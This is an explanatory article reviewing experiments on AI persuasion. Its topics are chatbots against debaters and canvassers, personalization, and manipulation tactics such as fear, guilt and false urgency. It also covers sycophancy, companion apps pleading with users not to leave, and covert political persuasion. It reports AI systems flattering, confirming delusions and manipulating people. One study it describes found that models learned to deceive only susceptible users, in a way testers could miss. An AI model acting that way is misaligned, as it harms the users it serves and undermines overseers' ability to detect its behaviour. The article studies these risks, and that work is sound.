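The fourth experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence relative to a control conversation, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

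In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants received another £1 and could give some to the charity, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

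### Many claims, delivered fast

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive than the humans because it could fit more information into a conversation, which they measured by counting checkable factual claims. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI had no clear advantage.

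Participants' ratings support this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI had understood them fell by about half as much. An experiment on lifestyle choices is consistent with this explanation. GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader and offered practical details such as vegan brands to try, according to the University of British Columbia's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025). It was also more agreeable, so its facts may not have been the only reason it did well.

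The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, though. The 2026 paper reports that 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, which implies that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. They were still as persuasive as an AI that made about twelve, so good debaters apparently persuade more with each claim. Slowing the AI also changed other things, including the length of its messages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the claims.

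Information density also explains changes in people's opinions better than changes in their actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, for example on nuclear disarmament. In the second of two studies, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Facts about the issue changed opinions more than any of the seven other strategies but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies.

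The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the signatures they produced came mostly from existing supporters. A campaign may therefore need a different chatbot to win over opponents than to get supporters to act. For this reason, Claude explained what a gift would achieve in the donation experiment instead of arguing about policy.

### Does the chatbot need to know its audience?

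Ever since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, people have worried that AI would persuade by exploiting personal data. The British experiments of 2025 gave little support to this worry. The researchers told some models what participants thought about the issue and why, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and party. None of these methods increased persuasion by more than a point. Earlier, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to each reader were no more persuasive overall than its generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion about tailoring. It also found no clear benefit from conversation over a single message, but the later and much larger British experiments found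 a substantial one.

Other results are more favourable to personalization. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested donation appeals in two studies, and personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of them. Messages personalized for the wrong sort of reader did worst in both, so a persuader with inaccurate data about readers might do better with generic messages. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the findings conflict because researchers personalize in different ways. Some use a person's opinions or demographic details, while others argue that only deeper traits such as personality will help. Despite public worry about personalization, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested it.

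The small effects also offer only limited reassurance, because they don't show that adapting to a person is useless. A chatbot with no data about the woman with insomnia can still respond to what she types, for example by talking about side effects if she says she is worried about them. The experiments therefore measured what a file of personal data adds to a conversation that already adapts to her, which seems to be very little.

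### Reluctance to argue with a machine

Another explanation is that people argue back less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's view, but some participants believed they were talking to another human. Those who knew it was an AI wrote "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own position and changed their minds more.

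Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see no chance of changing a chatbot's. Many participants said that an AI can't really hold opinions or that its position is fixed in advance. So they listened instead of arguing, and missed the chance to remind themselves why they disagreed. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to persuade it. Tomaino reports that the advantage also shrank when participants received a one-way message and couldn't argue with anyone.

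People may also trust an AI's motives more than a human opponent's. Zakary Tormala, a psychologist at Stanford, says they see the AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*).

However, PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people knew they were talking to an AI. Arguing about a conspiracy theory may matter more to people than arguing about exercise, so they might argue back whether the opponent is a person or an AI. The contest with the debaters doesn't settle whether knowing makes a difference, because although participants weren't told who was human, an instant reply of 294 words must have let many of them guess. When the AI wrote short,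 slow messages, people rated it as more human. They may then have argued with it more, which could explain part of the tie.

### Is this rational persuasion?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, regards what chatbots do in experiments like these as rational persuasion, not manipulation. Lin and colleagues likewise wrote that their chatbots succeeded by politely providing facts and not by skilled manipulation. Someone could build a more ambitious argument on these observations:

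1. Chatbots change people's minds by giving them evidence.
2. Giving people evidence respects their reason.
3. Influence that respects people's reason is not manipulation.
4. Therefore, chatbots that change people's minds are not manipulating them, and their persuasion is harmless.

The claim about harm doesn't follow even if all the premises are true, because good reasons can lead to bad results. In El-Sayed's example, a person developed an eating disorder after sound advice about healthy food. The claim about manipulation is more plausible.

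The first premise is roughly right about opinions, but the petition experiments suggest that chatbots get people to act by other means. Chatbots also say things in arguments that aren't evidence. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found fallacious reasoning in about one in six messages from both humans and models.

The second premise is the weakest, because false claims are not evidence and people are bad at spotting them. In the contests with human experts, participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). False claims were also as closely associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared persuaders who argued for correct and incorrect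 answers to questions. Being wrong reduced the success rate much less for AI than for humans. Humans succeeded 59% of the time when they were right and 34% when they were wrong, while AI succeeded 81% and 71% of the time.

False claims may be a fault in today's models rather than part of how they persuade. The Llama experiment supports this view, since inventing information did not make the model more persuasive. But it also suggests that inaccuracy doesn't make a model less persuasive, so a company that wants only to change minds has little reason to pay for accuracy.

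Card stacking can mislead people even when every claim is true. Suppose researchers have published twenty findings about the woman's sleeping pill, ten favourable and ten unfavourable, and the chatbot tells her only the ten favourable ones. If it had picked ten at random, the chance of getting only favourable findings would be 1 in 184,756. If she assumes the selection was fair, she will reasonably conclude that almost all the evidence supports the pill. But if she knows the manufacturer chose the findings, she should conclude only that ten favourable findings exist. The evidence therefore helps her reason only if she knows how the chatbot selected it.

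The number of claims also makes them hard to check. The AI made about 37 claims in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds. If the woman needed two minutes to check each claim, checking them all would take about an hour and a quarter. She could ask the chatbot whether it is sure, but it may only respond with more arguments. MIT Sloan describes a study of management consultants in which a model defended its answer more strongly the more they challenged it.

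A person talking with an AI doesn't have to check everything it says. The text stays on her screen, so she could look up the two or three claims that matter most to her, and people also trust much of what doctors tell them without checking it. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why a larger number of claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument a particular person finds convincing, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The first two are compatible with rational persuasion. In the third, the person is responding to the quantity of evidence without having judged any of it.

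The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities. The follow-up survey is weak evidence against the third, because opinions formed without much thought tend to fade quickly, and the AI's effects lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'.

Whether the argument succeeds also depends on how manipulation is defined. If manipulation has to be hidden, Lin's chatbots were probably not manipulating anyone when they told the truth, since participants knew the chatbots' purpose. The reward model is easier to call manipulative on Klenk's account, in which manipulators are indifferent to reasons. That system drafts a dozen replies and sends the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. It may well send good evidence, but only because good evidence happens to work. A chatbot that gave accurate evidence, disclosed which side it was arguing for and left people time to check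 would come close to rational persuasion. The most persuasive versions in the 2025 experiments did not come close, because three in ten of their claims were false.

### Using the same power to correct false beliefs

The best-known benefit of persuasive AI is that a short conversation can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this on 2,190 believers. Many psychologists had thought that counterevidence has little effect on such beliefs because they meet deep needs. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier counterevidence had been too weak and too general. In their study, GPT-4 Turbo could respond to the particular evidence that each person found convincing, which a leaflet about the moon landings can't do for every reader.

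The finding also partly supports the rational-persuasion argument. Many believers in conspiracy theories changed their minds when a chatbot answered their actual reasons, even though such believers are thought to be especially resistant to reason. But similar models can also persuade undecided people to believe conspiracy theories, so a chatbot's success at changing minds doesn't prove that what it says is true.

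Persuasive chatbots could leave the public better or worse informed, depending partly on which sources of information they replace. In the 2026 experiments, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones. Someone who uses an accurate chatbot instead of a partisan website may learn something even if the chatbot was set up to persuade them.

A health agency could use the same methods to argue for a vaccine. If its chatbot made 37 true claims in 15 minutes, parents would have no more time to check them than the woman has to check claims about her pill. Parents could tell the agency's chatbot from a careless one only by looking up its claims, which would all turn out to be true.

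## Manipulative tactics and emotional dependence in chatbots

A chatbot can influence someone without giving evidence. It could tell the woman with insomnia that her tiredness is endangering her children, agree with everything she believes about her pill, or plead with her when she tries to log off. Researchers have tested all these approaches on people. Fear and guilt have worked less reliably than one might expect. Flattery may be the bigger worry, because people like it and ordinary training can produce it without anyone asking for it.

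### Eight tactics in three countries

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one of the largest tests of manipulation by a chatbot. They measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics and how effectively it changed what people believed and did. Their nine studies covered three subjects and had 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India.

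Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Some rated a public policy, some divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and some chose between two food supplements. Two groups then exchanged messages with Gemini, which had a hidden instruction to steer them towards one side. The researchers also told Gemini to use manipulative tactics with one group, and not to deceive anyone or invent information with the other. A control group instead read cards that also favoured one side.

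Another AI model then searched Gemini's replies about public policy for eight tactics. The examples here come from an imaginary sales pitch for a sleeping pill.

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | "Every bad night brings a stroke closer" |
| Appeal to guilt | "Your children deserve a mother who is awake" |
| Maligning a group | "Doctors who oppose this pill only want your money" |
| Doubt about other sources | "You can't believe anything the newspapers print" |
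| Doubt about one's own perception | "You only think you slept well last week" |
| False promise | "You will never have a bad night again" |
| Pressure to conform | "Everyone your age takes something" |
| False urgency or scarcity | "Order tonight, before they run out" |

The last two exploit Cialdini's principles of social proof and scarcity.

Gemini used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers told it to, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common. In a separate test with AI models playing the users, Gemini used the tactics in 22.3% of replies when it had only a hidden goal, but in 1.9% when its task was to help the user decide. A persuasive goal therefore seems enough to produce some manipulation. The rates are uncertain because the model that counted the tactics was about 95% accurate on clear examples but 57%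 accurate on difficult ones.

### Why more tactics did not reliably mean more success

The table gives the share of people who changed sides, among those who had started out disagreeing with the cards or with Gemini.

| Subject | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to use the tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

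On public policy, telling Gemini to use the tactics more than tripled how often it did so, but raised the share of people who changed sides by only about three percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Some tactics may put people off, since people changed their minds less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. They changed their minds more often in conversations that maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Both versions also made ordinary arguments, which may account for most of the persuasion.

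On food supplements, the version told to use the tactics changed significantly more minds than the version with only a hidden goal, which suggests the tactics can work. Nobody counted the tactics in those conversations, so the evidence that using them more often does not always bring more success is mostly about politics.

The supplement results are also odd because Gemini with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards. Among people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted supplement, 50% of those who talked to Gemini became much more convinced, compared with 58% of those who read the cards (odds ratio 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). The researchers presented the cards as reviews by people who had tried the supplements, which may have made them unusually convincing. Participants also found Gemini repetitive on this subject and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of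 5, compared with 4.3 on policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training on health made its conversation duller.

The quality of the cards also affects the comparison between subjects. Gemini looks most powerful on investments partly because the cards on that subject were weak. They made only 17% of people much more convinced of a view they already leaned towards, compared with 49% for Gemini when it was told to use the tactics. On supplements, the figures were 58% for the cards and 59% for Gemini with the same instruction.

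The researchers also asked people to act on their new opinions. Talking with Gemini raised the share who agreed to sign a petition from 34% to about 40%, and the share who invested a small bonus from 52% to about 61%. It did not clearly increase donations or orders for a trial of the supplement. These effects are causal, but the charities, funds and supplements did not exist, and participants could lose at most a bonus of a few dollars. People may be more careful with their savings, but a real swindler could also work on them for weeks. Results differed between India and the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from one country may not hold in another.

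### Steering people towards a bad choice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people choices that had a best answer, whereas neither fund in the DeepMind experiments was clearly the wrong choice. Half of the participants made three shopping decisions, such as picking a fitness tracker. One tracker met the stated needs and budget, while the others cost too much, required a subscription or showed signs of being a scam. The rest considered emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. They could deal with the problem constructively, withdraw, vent their feelings or blame themselves.

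Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of the chatbot gave impartial help. Another had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. A third had the same goal and a list of manipulative strategies from the psychological literature.

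| Change after the conversation | Impartial | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, towards a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shopping, towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, towards a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Sabour and colleagues report the size of these differences as Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions:

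*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

The hidden goal alone had an effect size of 0.68 on harmful changes in both kinds of decision, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 is large. The effect sizes match even though the gap was 33 percentage points for shopping and 30 for emotional problems, because the formula gives more weight to differences near 0% or 100%. Some of the harmful changes were switches from one bad option to another, not from a good option to a bad one.

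The list of strategies did not significantly change how many people ended up with a harmful option. That fits the DeepMind results on policy, but tactics may still matter. The researchers had told both manipulative versions to consider the person's vulnerabilities before replying, so the version without the list may have used similar tactics anyway. The version with the list mostly relied on pleasant associations, such as how happy the buyer would be, and used guilt in only 2% to 5% of its replies.

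Few participants seemed to notice the manipulation. When they described their impressions, 13% to 29% of those who had shopped with a manipulative chatbot mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 8% to 10% of those who had discussed emotional problems. At least three-quarters of every group called the chatbot helpful. However, the purchases and quarrels were imaginary, and people may be more careful with their own money and friends.

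### How a model learns to flatter

In both experiments, researchers gave the model its manipulative goal. Without any such instruction, a model can still become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Post-training rewards answers people prefer, so if people slightly favour answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. Developers usually automate the rewards with a preference model, a second model that learns to predict people's judgments. A 2023 Anthropic study found that both people and preference models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

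In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened other signals that limited sycophancy.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models, now obsolete, to win approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users who responded well to these tactics. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

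Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose 60% of users approve of honest advice, whoever they are. A flattering lie wins approval from 90% of susceptible users but only 20% of the rest. If 2% of users are susceptible, lying to everyone earns an average approval of

0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 20% = 21.4%

Lying only to the susceptible users earns

0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 60% = 60.6%

Honesty towards everyone scores 60%, so training slightly favours the targeted lie. The lie is also hard to detect, because a tester who tried the model on 50 random users would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible ones. Further safety training helped in some experiments but made the manipulation subtler in others. The results show that training can produce such targeting, but because the users were simulated, they do not show that any commercial chatbot does it.

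### What flattery does to people

Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done, and published the results in *Science* in March 2026. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the research, reports that people who read the same accounts approved 39% of the time, and that the models' approval rate was on average 49 percentage points higher. The team also found that the models sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum, all chosen because most commenters had decided that the writer was in the wrong.

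The Stanford team then ran experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. After a single conversation, those randomly assigned to a sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. The early version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests this may be because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The effect on intentions is causal, but the team did not check whether friendships suffered, and some participants may have been right about their conflicts.

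People trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In October 2026, Braden Hall and William Hart reported a similar preference among 438 people who discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. Lee (2026) writes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that participants enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more, but felt they learned more from one that challenged them and wrote longer replies to it. A popular chatbot with its ordinary settings had much the same effect as the agreeable one. Lee concludes that users share responsibility for sycophancy because they keep choosing it. This is partly fair, but someone who asks whether she was wrong to shout at her sister usually can't tell that another chatbot would have answered differently.

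Training a model to win approval, without caring whether it does so by giving good advice, is manipulative under Klenk's account but not under accounts that require an intention to hide the influence.

### Delusions and delegated decisions in real conversations

Researchers can't ethically encourage delusions in experiments, so most evidence about them comes from observing real users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Anthropic's Claude.ai. Claude rated each conversation for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand moral judgments over to the model, or let it make personal decisions. On a test set, over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human rater's on a four-level scale.

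Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the model confirmed a delusion or presented invented information as fact, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

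In conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, Claude more often endorsed what the user already believed than introduced a falsehood. In some conversations, users described being watched or followed, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". The claims often grew as the conversation went on. Other users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

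In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. The true rate is probably higher, because many people would never return to tell the chatbot what they had done. But the study can't show how many of them would have adopted the same belief without the chatbot. Someone who is becoming paranoid may seek out a chatbot, and its agreement may then worsen the paranoia. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Since roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, many of those users may have been ill before they used ChatGPT.

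User ratings of Claude from late 2024 to late 2025 fit the account of how training produces flattery. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Such conversations also became more common in this feedback over the year, especially after May 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave feedback changed.

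### Companion chatbots that resist goodbyes

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with an AI character. Many earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertisements, which gives their makers a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user says goodbye. Users did so in between 11% and 23% of conversations across three sets of real conversations, giving the app a clear signal that they were about to leave.

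The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps, saying goodbye after four exchanges. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation 37.4% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Their chatbots suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something worth staying for, or claimed to need the user. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation designed for wellbeing, never did this. Its results show that apps can avoid such replies, but they don't show that the other companies planned them.

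To measure the effect on real people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie and then send a farewell. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's reply, after which participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
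| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer, and because the replies were assigned at random, this effect is causal. The paper's summary reports up to 14 times as much engagement, a figure that is so high mainly because people who got a polite goodbye hardly wrote anything more. Many who stayed were not enjoying themselves. Of a sample who sent at least one more message, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely.

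Hinting that there was one more thing to say, which plays on the fear of missing out, apparently kept people in the conversation by making them curious. Telling users that Jessie needed them was the least effective tactic, and guilt did not explain why people stayed. These explanations rest on correlations between what people said they had felt and how long they stayed, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the effects themselves. Guilt might also matter more after months of friendship with a chatbot than after 15 minutes with an unfamiliar one.

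In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and judged the company behind it. The plea and the grabbed arm made them much more likely to say they would abandon the app. The hint did not, although people recognized it as manipulative. A company that tested its replies for both retention and complaints would therefore tend to choose the hint.

### Loneliness and dependence

An extra minute with Jessie is far from dependence, and companion apps can also help people. In earlier experiments, De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group,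 but if even some of those students were right, the benefit is serious.

But attachment can become painful. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, many users described something like grief. Some of the Claude users whom Sharma and colleagues classed as severely dependent asked whether to shower or eat first, dismissed help from family or therapists, and worried about reaching their message limits. Signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs or come to regret following Claude's advice were also more common in conversations where they were strongly attached to it or treated it as an authority. The harmful cases of hypnosis that Orne reviewed also involved long, intense relationships.

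It is hard to tell whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use chatbots heavily. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. At the end, those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so this is only a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less dependent.

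The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one does more good than harm. The benefits that De Freitas and colleagues measured came within minutes or days. A companion that cheers someone up every evening could still leave her with fewer friends after a year, and the four-week trial was too short to test this.

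## Does measured persuasion add up to harm to society?

A chatbot can sell one reader a sponsored book or keep one lonely person online for another minute. Whether such effects add up to harm for a whole country is a separate question. The argument that they do needs five premises:

1. AI systems can change people's minds.
2. They will reach people whom nobody is paying to listen.
3. The changes will accumulate, or last long enough to matter.
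4. Rival persuaders will not cancel them out.
5. People or institutions will end up worse off than they otherwise would have been.
6. Therefore, persuasion by AI systems will harm society.

Few researchers now dispute that AI can change minds, since it has out-persuaded champion debaters and professional fundraisers in typed conversations. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that AI is better than professionals at persuasion in general. When persuasion also includes building relationships and winning over a mass audience, Linch places AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional. But experiments may understate what AI can do, because most researchers avoid unethical tactics. The covert Reddit experiment was an exception, in which the accounts invented traumatic life stories, as a real propagandist would.

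Most of the disagreement is about whether AI will reach people outside experiments.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can persuade people who are using it for something else. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to use a new chatbot app. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, although the researchers paid participants for surveys and tasks. Those who enrolled spent about four weeks using the app for things like planning trips, and their trust in it rose slightly.

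The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. The 1,422 people in the stealth group got the chatbot with the hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income. It could add one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation, when the user brought up subjects such as jobs, money or taxes. The other 1,738 people used the ordinary version, and 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give the covert version a good chance of working, because few Americans have firm opinions about it and many everyday subjects lead to it.

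| | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

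The stealth effect is about as large as the effect of a campaign advertisement on opinions of a candidate.

One reason it was so small is that many people never received the message. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news to the app's daily digest and suggested financial topics on its home page, which raised the share to 60%. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

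The covert arguments also had little effect on the people who heard them. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those people, still a fifth of the overt effect. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words mentioning basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Hearing more of them didn't seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

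The stealth group was slightly more likely to say that the chatbot felt biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they kept using it as much as the other participants did, so a company may lose less business than these answers suggest.

The experiment covered only one issue, one restrained instruction and one app, so a real covert campaign could have a smaller or larger effect. A campaign about abortion would probably have been less effective, because people hold firmer views on it and only 0.04% of conversations on the app touched on it. Paying people to hold ten conversations a week also created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. But a determined company could train its model to persuade, rather than just instruct it to, or have it draw on biased sources, and its users might have trusted it for years. The participants also knew that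 they were in a study and that they might come across persuasive information.

The experiment is a poor guide to what happens when people ask for advice. The woman with insomnia brings up sleeping pills herself, so a chatbot with a sponsor doesn't have to wait for a chance to promote a product. People also bring up flights, loans and quarrels with a sister. They are therefore much less protected from covert sales pitches than from covert political persuasion, which has few openings in ordinary conversation.

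### What it costs to persuade a voter

A political campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to recruit people to talk to one, and Chen and colleagues estimated what this costs. In their experiment, a conversation raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained a month later. Recruiting people through a survey company or through advertisements on Meta's platforms cost between $2.39 and $3.68 per conversation, including computing. Each change of mind that lasted a month therefore cost between $48 and $74 ($3.68 ÷ 0.05 = $74).

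For comparison, they used a persuasive video that had about the same effect in the experiment. Showing it once as an unskippable YouTube advertisement would cost about five cents. They assumed that only 1% of its effect would carry over outside the survey, or 0.0005 voters persuaded per showing. The cost per persuaded voter would then be $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100.

The chatbot looks cheaper almost entirely because of that 1%, which was the lowest answer from any of the 12 specialists. With their median answer of 14%, the video would persuade a voter for about $7. Chen and colleagues did not reduce the chatbot's effect, though their transcripts showed that people who came through Meta's advertisements engaged less than paid survey participants. A "persuaded voter" here is also only someone who agrees with a policy. These estimates help in judging how bad things could be, but they aren't evidence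 that chatbots persuade more cheaply than advertisements.

Suppose a campaign wants to win a referendum in a state with five million voters, and shows all of them an advertisement offering a dollar for a conversation with its chatbot. When Chen and colleagues ran a similar advertisement, 8,253 people saw it and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

| Step | Rate | People |
|---|---|---|
| See the advertisement | Everyone | 5,000,000 |
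| Have a conversation | 0.9% | 45,000 |
| Change their minds at once | 13 points | 5,850 |
| Have still changed their minds a month later | 5 points | 2,250 |

At about $3.70 per conversation, the campaign spends $166,500, or $74 for each of the 2,250 people it persuades. They make up about one in 2,200 voters.

The share of people who engage matters far more than any other factor in this calculation. A chatbot that permanently persuaded everyone it talked to would win the campaign only 45,000 people, or 0.9% of voters. The original chatbot would win 125,000 if half the voters talked to it. A more persuasive model can therefore do little for a campaign if few people will talk to it.

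### The sceptics' case

Simon makes the same point without the arithmetic. He thinks being persuasive is easy compared with getting people's attention, and that people who already hold a view are difficult to shift. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic data that support him. In late September 2026, even with midterm elections approaching, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) report a survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the midterms. Most of the political questions people asked chatbots were factual, such as when the election was.

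Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive outside experiments as inside them, the effects should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. They also did worse than the polls had predicted, by about four points in key races, whereas effective late persuasion should have helped them beat the polls. Javaid (2026) adds in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes imitated most, won his Senate race in Texas.

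Election results are weak evidence, however. The Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and polls miss for many reasons. An AI-generated video is also just an ordinary advertisement made more cheaply, so its failure reveals little about conversation, where the experiments found AI to be strong.

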